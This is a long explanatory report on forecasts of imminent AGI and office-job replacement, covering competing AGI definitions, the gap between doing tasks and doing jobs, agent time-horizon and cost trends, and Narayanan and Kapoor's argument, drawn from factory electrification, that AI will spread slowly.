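# Expectations of imminent AGI and human replacement, and how they affect the adoption of AI

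## What is predicted, by whom, and what the words mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches humans across the full range of mental work. Many people who build, finance or sell AI predict that AGI will exist within a few years, and many of them also predict that it will replace a large share of office workers. Even if they turn out to be wrong, these predictions can change decisions people are making now, such as whether to learn a new tool, hire a trainee or enter a profession.

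The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in 1997, in a paper on military technology that almost nobody noticed. In 2001 a group of researchers wanted a title for a book about machines with broad abilities. By then "artificial intelligence" also covered chess programs and spam filters, so Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, suggested adding "general". This story comes from *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay on the Chinese technology site Huxiu about why people still hesitate to call OpenAI's GPT-6 AGI. The term once belonged to technical papers, as Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, and its meaning has shifted since.

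### What people mean by AGI

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is an economic measure, and it doesn't exclude physical work, so a strict reading might also require robots. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI more loosely, as systems that are "generally smarter than humans". According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles OpenAI published in 2026 put less weight on a future AGI and more on present concerns.

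Legg uses a scale that runs from "minimal AGI" through "full AGI" to superintelligence. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. Two people who agree about the pace of progress could therefore give dates for AGI five years apart because one means minimal AGI and the other means full AGI.

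Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders, uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is close to the top of Legg's human range. He has proposed a test, described in Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* (2026), in which a system is trained only on what people knew up to 1911 to see whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Under Legg's test, a system would have to pass every typical human mental task, and then teams of people with full access to its workings would have to search for months without finding a weak spot.

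Some critics say definitions of AGI demand too little, and others say they demand too much. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, in *No Virginia AGI is not imminent*, objects that Legg's phrase "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" quietly lowers the standard the two men had discussed a year earlier. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans it sucks*, an essay from an online forum, argues that the standard has risen so far that almost no living person would meet it. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a standard somewhere between the two, the "versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and describes how the criteria shift each time AI masters something that people thought required human intellect.

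This looseness led to conflicting claims in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, as Revell reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). Legg said the same month that it was too early to declare AGI. Neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), and no generally accepted test exists. Even on a single benchmark, a model's score can depend heavily on the software around it. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts an AI into unfamiliar game-like worlds without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. The organisation behind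 the benchmark warns that even a top score wouldn't prove AGI.

The definition of AGI also used to affect how much OpenAI owed Microsoft. Under a contract the companies revised in October 2025, OpenAI owed Microsoft a share of its revenue until a panel of independent experts confirmed that AGI existed. In April 2026 they dropped that condition and agreed that the payments would run to 2030 and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models to 2032. Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), an essay arguing that AGI won't arrive in the way people imagine, describes these terms. When a reporter asked Brockman at Astra's launch whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the word no longer had any bearing on the Microsoft deal and had become more of a guiding idea.

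### From one task to total employment

A tax adviser cannot tell from any of these definitions whether she will keep her job. Suppose she works forty hours a week at a small firm. She spends ten hours sorting clients' receipts and bank statements, twelve drafting returns, and six looking up points of law, such as whether a client who spent five months abroad owes tax in both countries. For another eight hours she talks to clients, some of whom are reluctant to disclose rental income. In the remaining four, she checks and signs the finished returns, and if one is wrong, she has to answer to the client and the tax office.

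Each of those five items is a task, a single piece of work. Her job is all five tasks together, plus responsibility for the result. Public argument about AI and work often conflates four claims, even though each can be true when the next is false: AI can do a task, it can do a whole job, employers will use it instead of people, and total employment will fall.

Even if the software that drafts her returns does it well, the claim that it "can do" the task needs a success rate. According to Huxiu, Astra can finish tasks of up to 12 hours unaided 50% of the time, but only tasks of up to 70 minutes 80% of the time. A firm that files tax returns would want a success rate well above 80%.

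Economists use the word exposure for the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. If software can handle the sorting, the drafting and the legal research, the adviser's exposure is 60% measured by tasks (three of five) or 70% measured by hours (28 of 40). High exposure means that her week could change a lot, but not necessarily that her job will disappear, since she might use the freed hours to take on more clients.

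Saying that software can do a whole job is a much bigger claim. It could do those 28 hours perfectly, and someone would still have to get the truth about the flat out of the client and answer for a bad return. A small San Francisco shop run entirely by an AI gives some idea of the gap between doing tasks and doing a job. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved leave without question and lost $62,000 in the first four months, which Huxiu attributes to poor judgement. One shop is only an anecdote, but paying rent and answering a leave request are easy tasks when taken one at a time.

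Even if the software can do everything the adviser does, her employer may still keep her. The law might require a licensed person's signature, the firm's insurer might refuse to cover returns that no human has checked, or clients might want to ring someone they know. The software might also cost more than she does once the firm has paid for its errors. Conversely, an employer who expects the software to be able to do her job next year can dismiss her this year, before anyone knows whether it will be able to.

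If the firm does let her go because AI does her work instead, that is displacement. It is also displacement if the firm doesn't hire a trainee it would otherwise have hired, though this is harder to spot because nobody is dismissed. Displacement in one firm, or in the whole profession, can happen without any fall in total employment. Cheaper advice may attract people who used to fill in the forms alone. Clients may spend what they save on things that other people make, and the adviser may find different work. But she may earn less in that work, or spend a year looking for it, even if total employment holds steady. The first three claims don't establish whether enough new work will appear, which is an empirical question.

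The definitions of AGI cover only what AI can do. Elon Musk's standard includes whole jobs. He said in September 2026 that by the end of 2027 AI should be able to do all digital work, meaning any task that doesn't require someone to change the physical world by hand. Legg's minimal AGI might not be able to do the adviser's work, because most people can't do cross-border tax. But software could do everything she does and still fail Hassabis's physics test, so she could lose her job to something he wouldn't call AGI. A forecast of mass replacement therefore also needs arguments about what employers will do and how the rest of the economy will respond.

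### How AI spreads, and how beliefs affect the spread

Adoption means starting to use AI regularly. The adviser has adopted the drafting software if she uses it every week. If she only says in a survey that she plans to use it, that is intended adoption, and many people don't follow through on such plans.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through an economy, together with the organisational changes it requires. In tax advice, this could mean that clients send their records in a form software can read, firms stop billing by the hour once a return takes ten minutes, and tax offices decide who is liable for the software's mistakes. These changes may take years, even though an adviser can adopt the software in an afternoon.

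A performative expectation is a belief about the future that changes what people do now and so affects whether it comes true. For example, the partners in the adviser's firm might stop training juniors because they expect AI to prepare all returns within three years. Three years later they would have few people who could do the work and would have to rely on the software, even if it worked badly. A belief can also make itself less likely to come true. If the adviser expects the software to replace her, she may refuse to use it or to correct its errors, and then the firm never gets it to work properly. Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that expectations also affect AI development on a larger scale, because people who believe that AGI is coming race to build it first and so speed up the development they predicted.

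### Who makes the predictions

An AI enthusiast, or evangelist, is someone who publicly promotes the belief that AI will soon transform work and life. The term is neutral. The most prominent enthusiasts are Hassabis, Sam Altman at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei at Anthropic, who all lead or founded AI laboratories. Amodei mostly avoids the word AGI and has projected AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks". He and Hassabis have both given a range of two to three years, but they made their forecasts nearly two years apart. Kanchwala cautions that their definitions differ and that agreement on a number doesn't make it right.

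Others supply or finance the laboratories. Huang sells the chips, and his post about AGI also mentioned the roughly 100,000 Nvidia processors behind Astra and the 400,000 still to come. Marc Andreessen invests in AI companies. Executives in other industries buy AI, and their predictions often concern their own staff. Online commentators also make predictions. Benjamin Todd, for example, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Many readers accused him of believing company hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) replies that he was too cautious.

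Enthusiasts in this sense needn't like what they foresee. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make the current AI boom possible, regards advanced AI as a threat to human existence. He has also said that optimists and pessimists differ mostly in temperament, and that he is "mildly depressed". Andreessen, by contrast, calls the pessimists naive ideologues or self-interested opportunists.

The same person often both welcomes AGI and warns about it. Legg and Hassabis are directors of the DeepMind Institute, which Google DeepMind set up in September 2026 to publish essays on AGI. Constantin reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026) that, in the launch essay, the directors expect the remaining gaps in AI's abilities to close soon but also worry about cyberattacks, biological risks and losing control of systems that improve themselves. Another of the institute's essays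 weighs eleven policies for coping with economic disruption. That September, Amodei called for the industry to slow its releases of the most advanced models, and Legg thought the idea "worth considering".

### Four views and where they part

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the US Congress in 2024 that policy debates tend to treat AGI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while the engineers pursue it as "an entirely serious goal". The disagreement has since widened into roughly four positions.

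The replacement view is that AGI is at most a few years away and will replace a large share of office workers. People who hold this view base it on the speed of recent progress and how little software costs compared with a salary.

Supporters of the gradual view expect capable AI to spread over decades and change jobs more than it removes them. They think firms, laws and habits take far longer to change than a model takes to build.

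The promotion view is that predictions of AGI persist largely because they benefit the people who make them. Laboratories that need investment and companies that sell chips both gain when others believe AGI is near.

Supporters of the useful-hype view accept that there is hype, meaning that public expectations exceed the evidence, but they consider it helpful. They argue that exaggeration attracts money and effort that new technology needs and that a sober appraisal would not have raised.

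People can hold more than one of these. A chip maker's prediction may be good for sales and also correct, and someone who expects AI to take decades may be glad of the hype that pays for it. The views do lead to different expectations on five points:

- How earlier forecasts turned out. A record of forecasts that were about right, or too cautious, would favour the replacement view. Dates that slipped again and again at no cost to the forecasters would favour the promotion view.
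- What has happened to employment. If the replacement view is right, losses should appear early in heavily exposed office jobs. The gradual view implies that duties change while most of the jobs remain.
- Whether expecting job loss makes people more or less willing to adopt AI. The useful-hype view is in some trouble if talk of replacement frightens off the people who would have to use the technology.
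- What companies do when their leaders expect replacement. They might cut staff for good, or cut and then rehire. They might also blame AI for cuts that have other causes, a practice known as AI washing.
- When high expectations end in disappointment or hostility. AI research has already gone through "AI winters", periods when funding and interest shrank after unmet promises, and anyone who thinks hype is useful has to show that the gains outlast the backlash.

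## The case that human-level AI is close and will replace most office workers

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, forecast that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI companies and the government should stop "sugar-coating" the prospect. His reason, he told Fox News, was that AI had advanced in two years from the level of a bright high-school student to close to that of a college-educated professional. According to the Free Press Journal, he thought entry-level staff were most at risk because so much of their work is routine, such as summarising long documents or formatting data.

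Amodei repeated the forecast in January 2026 in his essay "The Adolescence of Technology". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommends the essay mainly for its remedies, which include a progressive tax that could target AI companies' profits. The essay still gave a window of one to five years, as Kahn notes, so the latest date moved from May 2030 to January 2031. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO makes shocking admission about AI* presents old remarks as news, taking its figures from the 2025 Axios interview. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei was already changing his message by May 2026.

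Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, set the shortest deadline. In February 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that AI would reach human-level performance on most professional tasks. He said of the computer work done by lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months (quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*), which puts the deadline between February and August 2027. Suleyman was talking about tasks, but TechSpot reported that AI would replace most white-collar *jobs*. He did also speak of a "professional-grade AGI" that could do almost everything a human professional does. UTS (2026) complained that his prediction was back in the business press in May. Suleyman has since softened the forecast.

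The same month, Matt Shumer, whose company makes AI writing tools, published "Something Big Is Happening". Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening* reports that the essay has had more than 80 million views. An abridged version, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), compares the moment to February 2020, when few people were paying attention to a virus overseas. Most of the essay describes Shumer's own experience. "I am no longer needed for the actual technical work of my job," he writes. He says he describes an app in plain English, leaves his computer for four hours and comes back to finished software, which the AI has already opened, clicked through and corrected. He thinks the same will happen next in law, finance, accounting and medicine. He tells readers who tried AI and found it poor that the free versions are more than a year behind the paid ones.

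Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg have forecast when AGI will arrive, but their forecasts don't cover jobs. In October 2026 Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years and said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer," in the interview that Kanchwala reported. On 25 November Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50% and provisionally estimated it at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

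Kai-Fu Lee, who once ran Google in China and later founded the AI company 01.AI, predicted in 2019 that AI could displace about 40% of the world's jobs within 15 years. On 2 December 2026 he called that "a very conservative estimate", because "the speed of large language models and agents was faster than my prediction". Ganglani (2026), in *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%*, reports that Lee considers analysis, brainstorming and strategy most at risk, along with much of the work of carrying out plans. Lee didn't give a new number or date.

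### The argument in five steps

Shumer comes closest to giving a complete argument. With what the others add, it goes like this:

1. AI's abilities are rising fast.
2. The cost of any given ability is falling, so work that AI can do soon costs far less than a salary.
3. AI agents, which are systems that carry out many steps on their own using ordinary software, can take over whole assignments.
4. AI speeds up AI research, so new abilities will arrive sooner than the present trend suggests.
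5. When earlier machines displaced people, those people moved to work that the machines couldn't do. AI can learn the new work as well, so this time they will have nowhere to go.

The case depends most on the claim that agents can take over whole assignments. If they can't, cheap and capable AI makes office workers faster rather than replacing them, and the tax adviser from the previous section files more returns. The claim about retraining also depends on this, since it is the same claim applied to jobs that don't exist yet. Faster AI research would only make replacement happen sooner.

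Critics often accept the argument's premise about what AI can do. Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier, who called Shumer's essay irresponsible, agree with him in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing* (2026) that AI can complete complex, time-consuming tasks at record speed, but they reject the conclusions he draws from this.

### How fast abilities are rising and costs are falling

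The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This is the model's 50% time horizon. It refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the AI may finish much sooner. In episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026), METR's David Rein explains the method using the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes.

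GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, could manage only tasks that take a person about two seconds. GPT-5 could manage tasks that take a person about three hours. According to Understanding AI, the length of the tasks that models can manage doubles every six or seven months. One of the harder tasks it describes, speeding up a trading program with custom code for graphics chips, takes a human programmer about eight hours. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, gave a doubling time of four to seven months at Harvard in September 2026, according to 赵颖's Chinese report of the event, *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻"AI未来"*. McCrory added that mass unemployment hadn't appeared.

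GPT-6 Astra's 50% time horizon was 12 hours in September 2026, about 1.3 doublings up from 4 hours 50 minutes. If the two figures are comparable, that increase took eight to ten months, close to the earlier pace. If the horizon kept doubling every six and a half months, it would reach a 40-hour working week in about eleven months and a 160-hour working month in about two years. But the same model could do only 70-minute tasks 80% of the time. Reaching a working week at that success rate would take five doublings, or nearly three years.

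Some agents have already completed much longer tasks. In April 2026 METR published early results from a benchmark called MirrorCode, in which agents completed coding tasks that would take a person weeks, including rebuilding a program of 16,000 lines. Such work is unusually clearly specified, though, because the original program shows what the new one should do, while a manager's request for "something to help the sales team" gives much less guidance.

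AI made great progress on open problems in mathematics during 2026. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). In November mathematicians and AI together proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the late 1970s. The theorem means that the permanent of a matrix, a close relative of the determinant, cannot be computed with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the matrix. By djbinder's count in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), 32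 of the 100 open problems that mathematicians discuss most were solved in about six months, more than between 1992 and 2025.

These results make it very hard to argue that AI only repeats what people have already written, but they are weaker evidence about office work. Software can check a formal proof, and a failed attempt does little harm. OpenAI's model made progress on about 9% of its problems, which is remarkable for open research questions, and OpenAI could ignore the rest. Office work is far easier, but somebody has to find the errors in it. For example, a proof checker can't detect that a tax adviser's client has left out the rent from a flat.

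The cost of AI is falling just as steeply. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In one extreme example, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. The average rate would have produced a fall of about 47-fold in 18 months.

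The estimate applies to a fixed level of ability, so an employer who always wants the newest model won't get the whole saving. An agent that works for hours also uses much more computing than a model that answers one question. Even so, the trend supports the second step of the argument well. Once AI can do a task reliably, the price of computing is unlikely to stop employers from replacing the person who did it, though the cost of checking the work might.

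### From tasks to whole assignments

Shumer's account of his Monday, including the four hours away from his computer, is one man's report about one kind of work. For other professions, he relies mostly on the managing partner of a large law firm, who uses AI for hours a day and finds it noticeably more capable every couple of months. The partner expects AI to be able to do most of his work before long, but he hasn't handed that work over yet.

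Anthropic has published much better evidence about its own staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Output per person rose in programming, sales and contract processing. It also rose for the same employees as they took up new tools, so better recruits can't be the whole explanation. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026), a summary of Anthropic's internal research, reports that Claude writes over 80% of the code the company merges. Anthropic's engineers later undo or delete this code about as often as code people wrote.

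Junior posts also fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hiring, and about a third of its machine-learning managers told the researchers that they were hiring fewer people because of AI. Amodei predicted this pattern, and one would expect to see it first at Anthropic. But the company still hired as many juniors as before if its total technical hiring tripled over the same period.

*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that, in the same research, 80% of the delays in sessions with Claude come from agents waiting for a person to reply. The median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so employees now build tools to keep track of it. Six agent hours for each human hour therefore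 doesn't mean that six times as much work gets done, and the increase may be far smaller.

Lee expects most of the disruption still to come, but he doesn't think faster models will remove the need for human accountability. "AI has a fatal flaw, which is that it can't take accountability," he told Ganglani's audience in a recorded interview. For every consequential task, he wants a human who directs the AI workers and answers to management, the board and shareholders. Shumer also expects some work to take longer to displace, including jobs in which someone must sign off and take legal responsibility, though he thinks this only buys time.

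Supporters of the replacement view can accept all of this, because an employer can cut staff without an AI that can do a whole job. If one accountable person with agents can do the work of five, the firm can let four go, provided that demand for its work doesn't grow. The argument therefore depends on how many agents' work one person can answer for. At Anthropic, whose staff know these systems better than almost anyone, people are already the bottleneck at six agents per person. Better agents may need less supervision, which would raise that ratio. As of December 2026, agents complete whole assignments in software, with people specifying and reviewing the work, but the evidence that they can do so in law, tax or marketing is mostly anecdotal.

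### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

If AI improves AI research, each generation could arrive sooner than the last. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement. Shumer believes AI has already crossed the threshold, and he saw "something that felt, for the first time, like judgment" in one of the newest models.

Google DeepMind has given mixed evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).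 In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements could be true. AI might contribute a great deal to each new model without progress speeding up, if each advance is harder to find than the last. The laboratory could also be releasing models more often, with a smaller improvement each time. Or Kavukcuoglu may have changed his mind in the six weeks between the statements. He had an interest in making the newest models sound impressive, but the October report came from the same company, and only that report included measurements.

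The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much it speeds up research. If writing code takes up 40% of a research project and AI makes that part ten times faster, the project takes 64% as long, so research goes about 1.6 times as fast. The rest of the project consists of choosing what to try, waiting for experiments to run and working out what the results mean. AI would have to take over most of that too for research to go ten times as fast.

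Technical workers report gains of about this size. In a survey of 349 of them, METR found that the median respondent thought AI tools had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, though METR gives reasons to doubt a figure that large. METR also distinguishes gains on tasks people already did from gains on tasks they take up because AI has made them easy. Zhou describes an Anthropic salesperson who used AI to build, in three or four hours, a dashboard that would once have taken engineers several days. The speed-up on that task is large, but if nobody would have built the dashboard without AI, the company has gained only what the dashboard is worth.

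AI is doing a growing share of AI research, but nobody has yet measured a clear acceleration in the results. The replacement view doesn't depend on one. At the existing pace, AI would still reach a 50% success rate on week-long software tasks during 2027.

### Why retraining might not help this time

Displaced factory workers could retrain for office jobs, and when the internet hurt shops, their staff could move into warehouses and services. Shumer says AI is different because it is a general substitute for mental work: "Whatever you retrain for, it's improving at that too." He doesn't expect any job done at a screen to stay safe for long.

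His argument applies to work done on a computer. In June 2025, two Anthropic researchers predicted that AI would automate white-collar work widely within a few years while robots lagged behind, and they warned of a "pretty terrible decade" (Fortune, 2025). In their scenario people could still find physical work, but a lawyer who became a roofer at forty-five would probably lose most of the value of her training and have to compete with other former lawyers. This step in the argument could therefore be wrong about total employment even if office workers fared very badly.

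New office work is also appearing. At Anthropic, writing instructions for agents, reviewing their output and monitoring them grew from 10% to 22% of employees' daily exchanges with AI in half a year, according to Zhou. Lee expects the person who directs AI workers to become "the most important job category in the company". Shumer could reply that AI will learn to review and direct too, and nothing about those tasks obviously prevents it. Responsibility is harder to hand to AI because a firm needs someone it can sue or dismiss, though it is unclear how many people that requires.

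In the model in Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, unemployment stays within its historical range even if AI roughly doubles the normal rate of economic growth, and wages hold steady or rise depending on the industry. Knowledge workers' pay and job prospects suffer only in scenarios where the economy grows faster than any economy ever has. On this model, anyone who expects Amodei's forecast to come true should also expect such growth. Society would then be much richer, and the problem would be getting some of the money to the people who had lost their jobs. Lee suggests taxing the wealth that AI creates, but he points out that poor countries probably won't have "the AI tycoons to tax".

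### What people inside a laboratory expect

In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 1,334 of its staff and 10,980 US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed sharply about what it would be able to do by 2030. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by then, compared with 39% of the public. When the polling firm Morning Consult asked the public again in September, the figure was 44%. Both surveys took place before the mathematical results of October and November.

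The gap is almost as wide when people consider their own work. Over half the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their present work by 2030, compared with only 5% of US workers. On average, staff estimated that AI could handle 75% of their working time, and US workers estimated 28%, according to 박정환 (2026), in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the research. The economists also ran each person's answers through their model of the economy. The median result for staff was growth of 17.1% in 2030, fast enough to double the economy in under four and a half years. The median for US adults was 5.4%, which would also be remarkably fast.

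Among both Anthropic's staff and US adults, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in the two groups. Sacher and colleagues conclude that staff and the public have similar ideas about how AI affects jobs but disagree about how capable it will become. Experience may explain part of that disagreement. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff said that it cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of US adults.

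The staff may know more, since they use the newest models every day. They also chose to work at a company whose founder expects AI to transform the economy, and many people who doubted it presumably never applied. The public sample came from an online panel that people join voluntarily, and the researchers left out anyone who answered "don't know" (between 12% and 21%, depending on the question). Staff could skip a question but couldn't answer "don't know". The 39% and the 91% are therefore not strictly comparable, though no plausible correction would close the 52-point gap.

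## The case that AI will spread slowly and change jobs more than it removes them

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects AI to change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, but over decades. He and Sayash Kapoor made this argument in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". By "normal" they mean that AI will spread much as electricity and other general-purpose technologies did, slowly and with a lot of reorganization.

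Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities keep rising fast, though readers often take their view for a bet that AI will stop improving. In their 2025 guide to AI as Normal Technology, they found it strange that interest in the essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people. By the same reasoning, they wrote, a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't make anyone doubt their view. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 are therefore weaker evidence against it than they might seem. But this also makes the view hard to test, since only changes in output, employment and the way firms work could refute it, and those take years to appear.

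### From a model to a reorganised firm

AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a talk Narayanan gave in Seoul that July, divides AI's path from laboratory to economy into four stages. First, a model gains an ability, such as reading bank statements. Second, a company builds a product on it, such as a program that turns a client's statements into a draft tax return. Third, advisers start using the program and learn where it goes wrong. Fourth, firms, clients and tax offices rearrange their work around it, which Narayanan calls adaptation.

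Different people control each stage, so progress at one doesn't automatically speed up the next. A laboratory may release a better model every few months, but the company that sells the tax program still has to make it work with smudged scans and a fifteen-year-old client database. Advisers need time to learn it, and they have little in the busy season. A new model doesn't change the firm's insurance contract or the law on who may sign a return. Narayanan thinks adaptation takes decades and hasn't really started even in software engineering, where workers took up AI agents early.

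He and Kapoor also argue that deployment is different from diffusion. A company can release a new ability to hundreds of millions of people in a day, and most of them may ignore it. Almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. But use rose dramatically once GPT-5 chose the model automatically, which is less helpful to their case. The obstacle had been the menu for choosing a model, and OpenAI removed it with one release. Some of what looks like slow human adoption may just be awkward product design, which AI companies have a strong incentive to fix.

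The slow stages might also hold back the fast ones. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains this part of the essay by saying that if AI has to learn from real use, each advance must wait until people have widely deployed the last one. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*, give the example of self-driving cars, which took decades. Second Thoughts also records the reply that an AI that becomes extremely good at programming may pick up general skills and apply them elsewhere with little feedback. That seems plausible for legal research, where most of the material is in writing, but less so for things nobody has written down, such as which of a tax firm's clients tend to forget a bank account.

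Economists have reached similar conclusions by estimating how many tasks AI will affect. In "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (2024), Daron Acemoglu of MIT multiplied three estimates: the share of tasks in the US economy that AI could affect (about 20%), the share of those for which firms would find AI profitable within ten years (about 23%), and the cost saving on each task where they use it (about 14.4%). The result is a total productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade.

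The 23% came from research on computer vision and is out of date because the cost of AI has fallen so fast. If firms found AI profitable for every exposed task, the gain would be 2.9%. That is still far below the 17.1% growth in a single year implied by the median answers of Anthropic's staff. To approach that, AI would have to affect far more than 20% of tasks or save far more on each. Acemoglu's 20% estimate is probably too low, since it predates today's agents.

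### Forty years of factory electrification

A typical factory of the 1880s had one steam engine or water wheel, which turned shafts that ran the length of each ceiling. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The shafts turned all day even if only one machine was in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room. The machines had to stand in rows along the shafts, even if that didn't suit the order of the work.

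As Devine (1983) recounts in *From Shafts to Wires*, factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved little, because fuel made up only about 0.5–3% of the cost of production. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter buildings and shut down one department without stopping the rest. In 1901 an engineering professor, F. B. Crocker, reported that factories often got 20 or 30% more output this way from the same floor space, machinery and number of workers.

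Most factories took decades to adopt electric motors. Electric motors probably first drove factory machines in 1883. They made up less than 5% of factories' drive capacity in 1899, 25% in 1909 and about 78% in 1929. One Maine shoe factory was still using an electric motor to turn its old shafts in 1962.

Old factories that still worked were a large part of the reason electricity spread slowly, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999). An owner with a serviceable steam-powered plant couldn't profitably scrap it. In the 1920s, when conditions for investment were good, firms built new plants around electricity. Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital had been growing by less than 1% a year, but between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year. The labour market also contributed to this rise. Mass immigration from Europe had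 ended and real industrial wages were 50–70% higher than a decade earlier, so employers had a strong reason to get more out of each worker.

Narayanan concludes that AI agents won't work as "drop-in replacements" for staff, just as electric motors didn't work as drop-in replacements for steam engines. He says it took 40 years to develop factories that made good use of electricity, and that AI will need a similar reorganisation.

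Newer research makes the delay look less inevitable. Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, compared industries that needed a lot of energy with those that needed little, at different distances from early hydroelectric plants. They found that electricity raised labour productivity quickly and that organisational changes soon followed. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, studied records of individual factories in North Carolina, where the share of cotton mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. Factories within 30 km of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to electrify, as were those owned by corporations, probably because corporations could raise money more easily.

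Much of the forty years may therefore have been spent waiting for power lines and capital. Firms already have the internet connections they need for AI, and they can usually pay for it by the month, so AI should spread much faster than electricity did if wires and money were the main delay. The comparison holds better if the main delay was owners' reluctance to replace working factories, because most firms are also reluctant to replace working procedures.

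Damron also found that average wages rose in factories that electrified, with the largest gains going to the best-paid workers, while labour's share of output fell. So even if AI mostly changes jobs rather than removing them, workers could still receive a smaller share of output.

### Obstacles that shrink as AI improves

Most jobs include tasks that AI does badly. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, describe software work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich", in which AI compresses only the middle layer. Narayanan estimates that this layer, coding and debugging, is perhaps a third of the work, so even if AI did all of it instantly, about two-thirds of a software engineer's job would remain. In Wladawsky-Berger's (2026) account of their argument, the remaining work is deciding what to build, checking it and taking responsibility for it,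 and understanding the code and the business well enough to do both.

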